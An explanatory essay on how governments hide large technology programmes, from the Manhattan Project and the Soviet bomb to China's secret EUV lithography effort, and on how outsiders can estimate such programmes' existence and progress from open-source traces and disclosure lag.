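# Secret state technology programmes: how they stay hidden, why outside estimates lag, and how to detect them

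## What a hidden state programme is and what an outsider must judge

A hidden state programme is a large technical project that a government runs while concealing its existence, purpose or progress. The Soviet atomic bomb project is a well-documented example. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Declassified files show that on 20 September, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb (Burr, 2009). President Truman announced the explosion three days later.

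Many of the analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers who had come from the wartime American bomb project, according to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and they had agents' reports and intercepted letters to work with. Most people who want to know whether a state is running a secret project have much less. Journalists and academics have no access to secrets and depend on open-source evidence, which anyone may lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, patents, company registers and job notices. From this they must judge whether a programme exists and how advanced it is. They can err by missing a real programme or by believing in an imaginary one.

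### The vocabulary of state secrecy

Classification is the formal act by which a government marks information as needing protection from disclosure. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), on which the Pentagon's 2024 rules are still based, sets out three levels for the American system. Officials choose among them by the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order covers only information. Officials can classify a factory's plans, its purpose and the names of its engineers, but an outsider can still photograph the factory by satellite.

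A security clearance, the official finding that a person is fit to hold secrets at a given level, does not give access to every file at that level. Someone in authority must also determine that the holder needs the particular information to do an authorised job, a requirement called need-to-know. The rule is strictest in special access programmes, US secret programmes with tighter limits on access than ordinary classification. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts each of them to the minimum number of people necessary. A companion rulebook, the department's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), also requires that someone already inside nominate each candidate. A general with a Top Secret clearance who has never heard of a programme therefore cannot ask to join it.

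A compartment is a portion of secret information with its own list of people who may see it. The Pentagon places compartments under broader groupings called umbrellas and divides them into sub-compartments. Access to a compartment normally includes its sub-compartments, but not other compartments under the same umbrella. Compartmentalisation means dividing a project in this way so that each worker learns only what their own task requires.

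Silence is not always enough, because outsiders can see some of what a programme does and will wonder about it. A cover story gives them a false but innocent explanation. *Cover Stories*, an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' bulletin on government secrecy, reprinted a draft Pentagon rule from 1992 that allowed cover stories for the most secret programmes, provided they were believable. In May 1956, as the CIA was bringing its first U-2 spy planes into service, the US civil aviation research agency presented them to the public as research aircraft, according to declassified documents described by Dreamland Resort, an aviation enthusiasts' site. The pilots were officially test pilots for the manufacturer, Lockheed, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. But a cover story also gives outsiders something to check. A research aircraft, for example,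 should produce roughly as much research as its flying hours suggest.

A trace is anything observable that a programme leaves behind, such as a building, a purchase, a heat source or a gap in publications. Radioactive dust revealed the Soviet test. Earlier, from January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is used to separate uranium metal from ore, and Steury finds no non-nuclear use for so much of it. American journals also left a trace in 1940 and 1941, when they carried so few articles on the atomic nucleus that a Soviet physicist concluded the Americans had made the subject secret, according to a footnote in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

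None of these facts had to be secret on its own. Obama allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item does. Governments accept that harmless facts can together reveal a secret, and an outsider's whole method depends on the same idea.

### Existence, purpose and progress

A state may hide a programme's existence, purpose or progress, and can reveal one while hiding the others. In an "acknowledged" American special access programme, officials admit that the programme exists but keep its technologies and methods secret. In an "unacknowledged" one, they may not confirm its existence to anyone without authorisation. Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, was once unacknowledged, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A "waived" programme is an unacknowledged one whose details are shared in Congress with only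 the chair, the ranking member and a few staff of each relevant committee.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, began with all three hidden. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, and that his officials took this to cover even the project's existence. The secrecy wore away unevenly. By February 1945 several members of Congress had noticed large sums going to something called "Manhattan" and had heard of some of the production sites. One of them, Albert Engel, wrote to the Secretary of War that he had heard of a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product was supposed to be able to destroy Berlin. Engel had learned of the project's existence and, more or less, its purpose, though he thought the stories far-fetched.

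In the Soviet case, American officials had no doubt that Moscow was working on a bomb, but they did not know how much progress it had made. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He conceded that it was still impossible to determine the project's exact status, but gave a date for the first bomb anyway.

A government can announce a goal publicly and still keep a project to reach it secret. China's leaders have said for years that they want the country to make its own advanced chips, but the attempt in Shenzhen to build a machine for EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, went on in secret. An announced goal makes it reasonable to assume that some effort exists, though governments announce many goals that they never fund properly. The announcement doesn't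 show who is doing the work, where, how well, or whether the effort is anywhere near the goal.

An outsider therefore has to consider which claim each piece of evidence supports. A guarded building with its own power line is fair evidence that some programme exists, weaker evidence of what it is for, and almost no evidence that it works. Many bad arguments about secret programmes use good evidence that a programme exists to draw conclusions about its progress.

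### Workers, rivals and the public

A programme can be hidden from one audience and known to another. The audiences that matter most are the programme's own workers, the intelligence services of rival states, and the public.

The Manhattan Project kept its secret well from its own workforce, most of whom learned what they had been making from the news of Hiroshima. It failed badly to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained nearly everything about the bomb, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*. German physicists in British captivity were so surprised by the news that they suspected propaganda. Some information reached the American public through press leaks, and shortly before the bombing it was an open secret among Washington politicians and journalists that the Army had a new weapon involving atomic energy. Technical training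 also helped outsiders infer what was being hidden. Seven Indian scientists touring the United States in early 1945 alarmed security staff by asking to visit the uranium plant in Tennessee, then insisted that they had worked it out themselves.

A government may want to hide a programme from its own legislature even more than from a foreign enemy. The Manhattan Project's leaders worried about Congress. Wellerstein points out that Congress could have cut off the project's money, whereas Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it.

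A rival government can know about a secret programme years before the public does, as the U-2 shows. According to the Cold War Museum, the first flight over the Soviet Union took place on 4 July 1956, and the Soviet government protested on 10 July. Soviet radar could track the aircraft, but Soviet forces could not yet shoot it down, and Moscow kept its complaints private. Both governments kept the flights secret for almost four years, and the public found out only after a U-2 was brought down in May 1960.

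Public surprise is therefore a poor guide to what governments know. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, astonished the American public in October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) documents that US intelligence services had known of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of that year. Official silence about a suspected programme today is also hard to interpret, because the government may know nothing or may be protecting a source.

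Someone who works inside a compartmentalised programme can be honest and well placed but still wrong about the programme as a whole. An engineer who tells a reporter that the laboratory makes vacuum pumps may be describing all they have been allowed to see.

One part of a government can know about a foreign programme's progress while another part is still circulating a wrong estimate. A CIA paper of 20 September 1949 repeated the mid-1953 date. That same day, the senior science adviser Vannevar Bush and several colleagues wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff supporting the findings from the detection of the Soviet test. The Air Force office that ran the detection system was so secret that only people with a high clearance and a need to know had any idea what it did. This secrecy may have contributed to the CIA analysts' error, which Burr attributes to their being disengaged from scientific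 intelligence work.

### Disclosure lag

The time that a secret survives can be given as a number. Disclosure lag is the date on which an audience learns of a milestone minus the date on which the programme reached it:

lag = date the audience learns − date of the milestone

Different audiences learn at different times, so a lag is well defined only if the audience is named. The dates for the Soviet test show this. They come from Burr's collection, except for the date of Truman's first report, which comes from a later article by Burr.

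| Audience | What they received | Date in 1949 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force technicians | Radioactive traces on an aircraft's filters | 3 September | 5 days |
| President Truman | A report of abnormal contamination, possibly from an atomic explosion | 9 September | 11 days |
| US Secretary of Defense | The Air Force's written conclusion that a bomb had exploded | 22 September | 24 days |
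| The public | Truman's announcement | 23 September | 25 days |

The middle column is there because to "learn" of something can mean to suspect it or to be sure of it, and the lag depends on which. The filters of 3 September set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111, so nobody who saw the readings that day could yet claim to know that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A stated lag should include how confident the audience was as well as who they were.

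It should also name the milestone, since one programme can have both short and long lags. A mine doesn't scatter evidence across an ocean as an open-air nuclear explosion does. According to Steury, the Soviet Union was extracting uranium by 1946 from deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. On 24 August 1949, at least two and a half years later, the CIA still could not estimate the scale on which the Soviets were exploiting low-grade ores. So for the same programme and roughly the same audience, the lag was days or weeks for the explosion and years for the mining. The longer lag did more harm, because the 1953 date rested mainly on the belief that Moscow was short of uranium.

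That date was a forecast, and its error is separate from the lag. The CIA's most probable date was wrong by nearly four years, but the lag for the test was under a month, even for newspaper readers. People who cite 1949 as proof that secret programmes stay hidden for years have usually confused forecast error with lag.

Finally, the date a state gives for a milestone may be false, because states have reasons to exaggerate their progress as well as to hide it. After Truman's announcement, the Soviet government did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Anyone who believed this would have calculated a lag of about two years, when the test had taken place less than four weeks earlier.

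### The order of the outsider's work

An outsider's first job is to establish what is being hidden and how, because the method of concealment determines which traces survive. Compartmentalisation leaves witnesses who each know only one piece of the programme. Cover stories leave records that look normal until someone compares them with other evidence. If the state has announced its goal, effort is better spent on assessing the programme's progress than on proving it exists.

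The outsider next judges how long the programme could plausibly stay secret, and from whom. A project that needs a visible test or thousands of staff is harder to hide than one that fits inside an existing laboratory. The outsider must make this judgement before searching for evidence, because it determines how to interpret a search that finds nothing. If a programme could easily stay hidden for five years, finding nothing after six months is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

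It makes sense to gather the evidence only after that, one kind at a time: publications and hiring, money and equipment, sites and power use, leaks and finished products. Each kind has its own blind spots, so relying on only one leaves gaps. The observer then has to combine the evidence, and the CIA's analysts failed at this step. They had records of calcium shipments, which implied that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but pre-war geological surveys implied that it could not have the ore. They trusted the surveys and explained away the shipments. Steury attributes the failure more to not piecing the evidence together than to any single gap in it.

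The last step is to correct for lag. If a kind of evidence usually reaches outsiders a year late, the newest evidence shows the programme as it was a year ago. The best estimate of its present state therefore adds a year of plausible progress, rather than the most progress anyone can imagine. The temptation to add too much is strongest just after an unpleasant surprise. In early October 1949, about two weeks after Truman's announcement, US Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the north-western United States. Burr observes that this bore little relation to the real situation. At the end of 1951, more than two years later, the Soviet Union could have delivered only a few bombs, and mass production started in 1953.

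## How isolated teams keep a project secret

The Manhattan Project's security officers did not expect to keep everything about it secret, but thought it more feasible to stop useful knowledge from getting out, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history. Compartmentalisation serves this narrower aim. Managers who use it assume that some workers will gossip, quit or sell what they know, so they try to ensure that no single worker knows much of value.

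The Manhattan Project was too big to depend on everyone's discretion. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its figures from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was so high that the project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250, though this counts anyone hired twice as two people. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turnover averaged 20 per cent a month. Most who resigned did so for everyday reasons, such as illness or a better job, and all of them still knew whatever they had learned there.

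### From split blueprints to the few who saw the whole

The first step is to split the task. The project's need-to-know rules required managers to organise staff into small teams, each on its own phase, and to forbid them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Officials also split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no recipient could tell much about the whole. They told equipment manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start up, their managers divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers to obscure what the materials were for.

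The next step is to separate the sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Each was remote and fenced, with checkpoints guarded day and night. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), nobody could travel between sites without permission from General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the project. Someone could therefore understand Hanford's reactors without knowing how a bomb would work.

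At Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, every badge carried a letter from A to D, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators*. People with a D could discuss the project only with others who had a D, while people with an A could talk to anyone. Coloured armbands showed which areas the wearer could enter. Such a scheme lets a guard enforce need-to-know without understanding the work.

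Officials also controlled documents and words. They classified the word "uranium", called Los Alamos "Site Y", and gave codenames even to well-known scientists. Some codes were weak. Plutonium became "94", its atomic number, and staff at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, gave their uranium-processing buildings numbers that began with 92, the atomic number of uranium. Censors read all mail to and from Los Alamos, and contractors had to account for their classified papers when a contract ended. Workers at Y-12 received a plausible but false account of the process and its product, with a warning that they were hearing it only to help them do their jobs.

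Someone still has to fit the pieces together, so the last step is to choose the few people who see the whole project. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes an estimate printed in *Life* magazine in 1945 that perhaps a thousand workers knew the project involved atoms, and a few dozen people in the country knew its full meaning. A thousand is about 0.8 per cent of the peak workforce, or 0.2 per cent of the half-million people who worked on the project at some point.

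The smaller figure is probably too low if "full meaning" means knowing that the goal was a bomb. Senior scientists generally did know that, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But the share was still small. Los Alamos and its associated sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, so even if all of them knew, that was less than 2 per cent of the peak workforce. Including the scientists in Chicago and Berkeley who knew would raise the share only slightly.

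### Groves, Oppenheimer and the Los Alamos memo

Physicists were used to sharing their results with one another, and many hated the system. Edward Condon, who came to Los Alamos from Westinghouse's research laboratories, lasted about a month. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early organisation, records that he resigned on 26 April 1943. He told the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

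Oppenheimer stayed at Los Alamos and bargained over its secrecy rules. On 21 June 1943 he issued a memo there on the "Dissemination of Information". Wellerstein describes it as an attempt at a compromise between the total exchange of information that most of the scientists wanted and the strict compartments that Groves wanted. Oppenheimer insisted that weekly colloquia were essential for solving hard problems. Scientists with a white badge, the highest grade, could attend lectures on the whole project's progress and main difficulties.

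Groves controlled what information entered and left the laboratory. In the same month he met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, to settle what the two laboratories could tell each other. They agreed to exchange only information that would benefit the work at both places. They named the people who could take part and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors, weapons and the timing of various developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were worrying that the links with other laboratories were inadequate.

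Los Alamos resembled one unusually large compartment, although it is often described as the exception to compartmentalisation. Groves could allow free discussion there because the laboratory was small and isolated, and because censors read its mail. He could not be as confident of secrecy on a university campus in Chicago.

### The price in time and errors

Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, made the most specific complaint. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realising they might produce enough uranium-235, the isotope in the Hiroshima bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said.

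The eighteen-month delay is one critic's guess, based on imagining how the project would have gone without compartments. Szilard also argued, on another occasion, that compartments had not been very successful because important information gradually leaked through them. The more that leaked, the harder it is to blame compartments for such a long delay.

Other witnesses were more moderate. Compton suggested in December 1942 that it might be wise to exempt more responsible people from the restrictions, because he feared that the lack of exchange was delaying solutions. British scientists who arrived late that year thought the policy had already made efficient work impossible, but they had a grievance, because the Americans also used it as an excuse to withhold information from them. James Franck, a German-born physicist, granted in September 1945 that the Army officers had been right to be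 unrelenting, but still thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. He is perhaps the best witness of the group, because he criticised the policy's effects even though he accepted the Army's case for it. These accounts don't measure how much work was duplicated, which would be hard to do without a similar project run openly for comparison.

Tracing particular errors to secrecy is just as hard. The first large magnets at the electromagnetic plant failed soon after they started running, because rust and dirt had bridged the gaps in their coils. Engineers blamed the manufacturer's standards of cleanliness. A supplier who doesn't know what a part is for may well misjudge how clean it has to be, but haste would explain the fault equally well. The danger to safety is clearer in principle, because workers who have learned a false account of a process can't recognise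 hazards that follow from the true one. This reasoning doesn't show how often anyone was actually hurt.

Groves denied that compartmentalisation traded efficiency for security. He later wrote that it was "the very heart of security" and that it also made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. This is a fair answer to a physicist who wanted to follow every interesting result, but it doesn't address Szilard's complaint that nobody knew who needed what. Need-to-know works only if someone can say in advance which facts a job requires. That is feasible for operating a plant whose design is settled, but much harder in research, where the useful fact may come from an unexpected place. Groves's rule probably did the least harm at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where most of the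 workers were, and the most in the laboratories.

### Leaks, spies and whom the system kept out

From September 1943, the Manhattan Project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, or about three for every thousand of the project's half a million workers. The figure comes from a declassified volume of the project's history, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless rather than deliberate. In 1943, investigators pursued several Protestant clergymen in the South whose sermons had contrasted the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

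Investigators also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. By February 1943 American agents knew that the Soviet Union was getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and the laboratory dismissed the suspects. In April 1944 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) learned of a Soviet agent with contacts in the Chicago laboratory. By then the agent had passed considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The worst losses were at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, both gave away secrets of the bomb. The project's counterintelligence staff learned of the spying there only after the war.

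The officials who ran the system did not realise that it had failed. A page of the internal history written in 1944, which Aftergood (2014) reported on when it was declassified, recorded the belief that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. They had caught some spies and took this as a sign that they were catching the ones who mattered. A government's confidence that nobody has penetrated its programme is weak evidence, because it knows only about the spies it caught.

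The compartments worked best against people who had little access and no organisation behind them, including most of the workforce and ordinary newspaper readers. They may also have kept out Germany and Japan, but project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage during the war, so it is not clear how hard either country tried. They did not keep out the Soviet Union, which made a determined effort to get in.

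Compartments limit what a randomly chosen insider can betray, but a spy service looks for people whom need-to-know rules already allow to see the important facts. The Soviet Union also had sources in three laboratories and could combine their reports, which the system was supposed to prevent its own workers from doing. Oppenheimer's open colloquia may have contributed to the leaks at Los Alamos, but Soviet agents also found sources in Berkeley and Chicago, where his memo did not apply.

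### Special access programmes and Congress

Groves applied his rule to politicians too, holding that no one should have access just because of rank or office. He and his colleagues gave way only when the project's budget became too big to pass without help from Congress. They briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944 and four senators in June. The seven men promised to keep quiet and got the funding approved, while nearly all their colleagues remained ignorant. Albert Engel, the congressman who had written to the Secretary of War, visited Oak Ridge in May 1945 with four other members of the House.

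Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, now requires the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees in Congress a report on these secret programmes by 1 March each year. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 10, §119*, lists the committees as the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers, with their defence subcommittees. The Pentagon cannot start a new programme until it has notified them and 30 days have passed.

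The duty to report covers both acknowledged and unacknowledged programmes, so the difference between them matters mainly to the public. A waiver reduces the number of people in Congress who are told. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can decide case by case to leave information out of the report if including it would harm national security, but must still give that information, with the reason, to the committees' chairs and senior minority members. With four full committees, that makes eight people, or a few more if the subcommittees' leaders count separately. The number is about as small as in 1944, but the briefing is now a legal duty, whereas the Army then granted it as a favour when it needed money.

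A related section bars officials from cutting off any access the committees already had to classified programmes when the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 became law, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*.

Given these rules, the fact that an ordinary member of Congress has never heard of a rumoured programme is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist, even if the member sits on a defence committee. A committee chair would know much more, but is also much less free to talk.

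### Huawei's chip teams

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes similar methods in China's semiconductor industry. The electronics company Huawei has sent employees to offices, factories and research centres across the country to work on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members of the semiconductor teams often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Teams with more sensitive tasks also have restricted phone access. One source said the teams "don't know what the other teams work on", and few people within Huawei know the full scope of the work.

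Huawei's methods closely resemble those of the American project in the 1940s. Dormitories provide some of the isolation of a remote town, and phone restrictions limit some of the communication that mail censors once controlled. But Huawei's staff are spread over many existing workplaces, whereas the American project built whole new communities. A few hundred extra beds in a factory complex are much easier to miss than a new town in the desert.

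The account relies on unnamed people familiar with Huawei's operations, and Huawei did not respond to the news agency's questions. A member of an isolated team knows the dormitory and the phone rules at first hand but not the size of the whole effort, so the account is more reliable on working conditions than on scale.

### What each measure leaves visible

Separate sites are the hardest measure to conceal. Construction at Hanford and Oak Ridge caused overcrowded housing, labour shortages and heavy traffic, and at Hanford the Army's purchase of land forced many residents to move and led to court cases. Rumours spread and local newspapers complained. American censors let papers near the two sites print a little harmless news because they concluded that complete silence would attract more attention. An outsider who reads only national newspapers would miss such local reports. But even the national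 press made a slip in late 1943, when a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, reportedly among the largest ever built from scratch.

Keeping workers on site replaces their daily commute with a weekly one. If a factory's staff arrive on Monday and leave on Friday, the car parks and nearby stations will be busy at unusual times, and the complex will need more beds, kitchens and laundry than its neighbours. Relatives and friends may notice that someone is never reachable on weekdays. Mines, big construction sites and many other innocent employers cause the same pattern, so it justifies a closer look but little more.

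When a buyer splits an order among several suppliers, each supplier knows about only one part. None of them can explain the programme, but each may remember an odd specification or an instruction to ship a component somewhere else for assembly. A patient investigator who finds several of them can start to piece the full order back together. Former workers can also provide such details. By the end of 1946, more than 560,000 people had left jobs on the Manhattan Project. Hardly any of them knew enough to describe a bomb, but many could have told an investigator what the buildings looked like.

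Censorship can reveal the subject it is meant to hide. On 28 June 1943 the American censorship office asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy in any form, and attached a list of substances that included uranium, plutonium and heavy water. The request helped to keep the topic out of the news, but anyone who obtained a copy would know which substances to read about. People's curiosity can also reveal the subject. According to a story that the Y-12 National Security Complex repeats, so many people looked up uranium in the reference books at the University of Tennessee that the edges of those pages became discoloured.

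## How false names and hidden staff lists protect a project

Compartmentalisation limits what each worker can tell an outsider, but the workers' names can also reveal a project, especially in a young field. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush, whose office then ran American research on uranium fission, wrote that it might eventually be wise to bring under government control "practically every physicist in the country having background knowledge of the subject", according to Wellerstein. The field was small enough for him to consider this. Anyone who learned that a dozen of those physicists had moved to the same remote part of New Mexico could have guessed why, even if none of them talked.

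A combination of skills can reveal even more. A laser specialist could be working on almost anything, but if that specialist shares a building with experts in molten tin and very precise mirrors, and all of them used to work at ASML, the group is probably building an EUV lithography machine. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General Groves feared that an enemy spy network might, in a similar way, reconstruct the whole Manhattan Project from stray phrases, names and places.

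To identify a secret project from its staff, an observer has to connect a person, a skill and a location. The state can seldom hide the skill, because records of the person's degrees and papers were in foreign libraries before the project began. Pseudonymous staffing means employing people under false names or keeping their names off every public record. A spy who steals a payroll of false names can't look up the employees' skills. If the project keeps its real staff list secret, someone who knows a scientist's name and speciality still can't tell where the scientist works.

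### Wartime aliases and postbox cities

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worked on the Manhattan Project as "Nicholas Baker" after his escape from Nazi-occupied Denmark. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, was "Henry Farmer". Both had won Nobel Prizes, and any physicist who saw their names together would have had a good idea of the project's purpose.

The project also used Bohr's alias in its own paperwork. A security memo of 5 February 1944, printed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bohr’s Safety*, gives its subject as "Nicholas Baker". Its recipient, Groves's scientific adviser Richard Tolman, presumably knew who Baker was, but a filing clerk did not need to. The memo also shows that an alias can do little for a famous man. Security agents were following Bohr and his son Aage. One agent described them as extremely absent-minded, and an agent had to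 save them from walking into traffic.

The Los Alamos laboratory kept its name and location off residents' mail by having them share one postal address, a numbered box in Santa Fe.

The Soviet Union also hid whole cities this way. Its closed nuclear towns did not appear on maps at first, and they had no public names until 1954, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. Officials then named each one after the nearest ordinary town and added a post office number. Arzamas-16, a centre of nuclear weapons research, was not in Arzamas, as the magazine Geographical notes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates its founding to 1946, so it had no public name for about eight years. Smaller secret sites had numbered mailboxes, and people called them "boxes". These included most Soviet design bureaus for weapons, aircraft and space, according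 to Wikipedia's *Closed city*.

A shared address hides specialists among people who have nothing to do with the secret work. NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* puts the population of the ten towns, workers included, at 600,000. Tomsk-7 had 100,000 residents, and all their mail went to a single box, according to Russian Life (1996). A foreigner who saw an envelope could not tell whether it was addressed to a reactor engineer or a schoolteacher. But a box that receives a whole city's mail must look odd to anyone who sorts the mail. The code names were also flawed, because each included the name of a real town near the secret one.

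### Wang Ganchang's hidden years

Wang Ganchang was a Chinese experimental physicist with a Berlin doctorate. In 1959 he led the group that discovered a particle called the anti-sigma-minus hyperon at the international research centre at Dubna, near Moscow. After the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, China's leaders moved him and other senior physicists full-time into the bomb project, according to the historian Zuoyue Wang (*Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, 2010).

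He became "Wang Jing", and his real name disappeared from the scientific world for 17 years, according to the Chinese popular-science newspaper 科普时报 (2025). He got his own name back in 1978, according to *我愿以身许国*, a television script by 逯 (2010) for the state news agency Xinhua. His family did not know what he was doing. In the script, his son recalls that when neighbours asked where his father had gone, his mother said he was "in a mailbox".

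A German researcher's short biographies of China's nuclear and rocket scientists, published in December 1975 while the alias was still in use, provide an unusually good check on how well this worked. In *Die Atom und Raketenforscher der VR China*, Bartke (1975) complained that the Chinese press revealed practically nothing beyond which institutions people belonged to. Yet he listed Wang Ganchang under his real name, with his post at Dubna and his Berlin doctorate, which he dated ten years too late. Wang's name had also remained in Chinese public life, since Bartke recorded that he became a deputy to the national legislature in September 1964, a month before China's first bomb test.

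Secrecy had hidden from Bartke where these people now worked, but not who they were or what skills they had. He still listed Wang Ganchang as deputy director of his old institute. He described Deng Jiaxian, another physicist, as a researcher at the Institute of Atomic Energy, although Deng had been put in charge of technical preparations at a separate weapons institute in the late 1950s.

In September 1999 China's leaders publicly honoured 23 scientists for their work on the country's bombs, missiles and first satellite. Eight of them had appeared in Bartke's 1975 table of nuclear and rocket scientists who had trained or held research posts abroad. One was Zhu Guangya, whose role was the last of the 23 to be declassified, according to 科普时报. Bartke had also identified him as an official of the national commission for defence science.

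Scientists are much easier to hide if foreigners have never heard of them. Yu Min, a hydrogen-bomb physicist, trained entirely in China, so analysts could not have found him through a table of foreign institutions. He remained anonymous for more than 30 years, until 1998, according to Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019).

### The false identity cards in Shenzhen

The engineers who left ASML for the secret EUV project in Shenzhen had also built their reputations abroad. Reuters based its account of how the project hid them on a few unnamed sources, and some details are better supported than others.

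According to one person familiar with his recruitment, a veteran Chinese engineer from ASML was surprised to find that his generous signing bonus came with an identification card in a false name. Once inside, the same person said, the engineer recognised other former ASML colleagues who were also working under aliases, and was told to use their false names at work.

A second person independently confirmed that recruits received false IDs, and said the IDs were meant to hide their identities from other workers inside the facility. Both people said recruits were told that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building, or even that they were there.

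Two people support the claim that staff had false IDs, but only one supports the story of the recognised colleagues. It is unclear from the account how many staff had aliases, or whether the cards were national identity documents or site passes. A site pass would hide an engineer's identity only from people at work, whereas a national card could also hide it from a landlord or a bank.

Two other people familiar with China's recruitment efforts told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and been allowed to keep their foreign citizenship. China officially prohibits dual citizenship and did not answer questions about the passports. Reuters gave no indication that the passports carried false names, so they seem to have been an incentive to move rather than a disguise.

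Other outlets soon repeated the story. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) mentions the fake names, but it summarises the Reuters investigation and adds no new witness. The Italian edition of Tom's Hardware (2025) adds that the false identities were meant to stop foreign spies from noticing so many specialists in one place. It attributes this explanation to Reuters' sources, but the Reuters account does not contain it. The explanation is a sensible guess that fits the guidance recruits received, but it should not count as testimony.

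### Hiding staff from one another

Bohr's alias was meant mainly for outsiders, since the physicists he worked with knew who he was. Hiding staff names from colleagues limits the damage from a leak inside the project, because a worker who talks can usually name the people they worked beside. With those names, a foreign intelligence service can look up each person's skills and perhaps approach their relatives. A worker who knows only aliases can still describe the building and the equipment, but can't hand over a useful staff list.

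In Shenzhen, the veterans work on the same project as about 100 recent graduates, who dismantle lithography parts to learn how they work. Most of the graduates have probably never met anyone from ASML, so the aliases should hide the veterans' identities from them effectively.

False names work badly among the veterans because they already know each other's real names, so a single defector from that group could expose everyone he used to work with. Requiring old colleagues to use false names even with each other still helps, because it keeps their real names from anyone else in the room and out of everyday paperwork.

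### Faces, phones and former colleagues

A new name doesn't change a person's face or fingerprints. Engineers who spent years in the Netherlands have probably left records of both in passport or immigration files, and a border officer with access to those files could connect an alias to its owner. The danger is smaller at home, where the state that issues the false identity also controls the registers used to check it, so biometrics mostly make it risky to travel abroad under the alias. They are also more useful to rival governments than to outsiders relying on open-source evidence, who can't search such files. Phone records can also show that someone spends every working week at one compound, whatever name is on the account, but few outsiders can lawfully obtain them.

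Personal ties are more useful to an outsider. Two current ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. People who turn down such an offer never enter the compound, but they may know which skills the recruiters wanted. Former colleagues may also notice who has left and stopped replying to messages. ASML can do little to gather such observations, because European privacy laws limit its ability to track former employees. Families get curious too. Many parents of people at Los Alamos wanted to know what their children were working on and why their letters home were so secretive.

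Past publications also remain available, and while China hides some of its EUV specialists, others work openly. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, leads a team at a Shanghai institute that files patents. Asia Times (2025) cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing EUV light sources in parallel.

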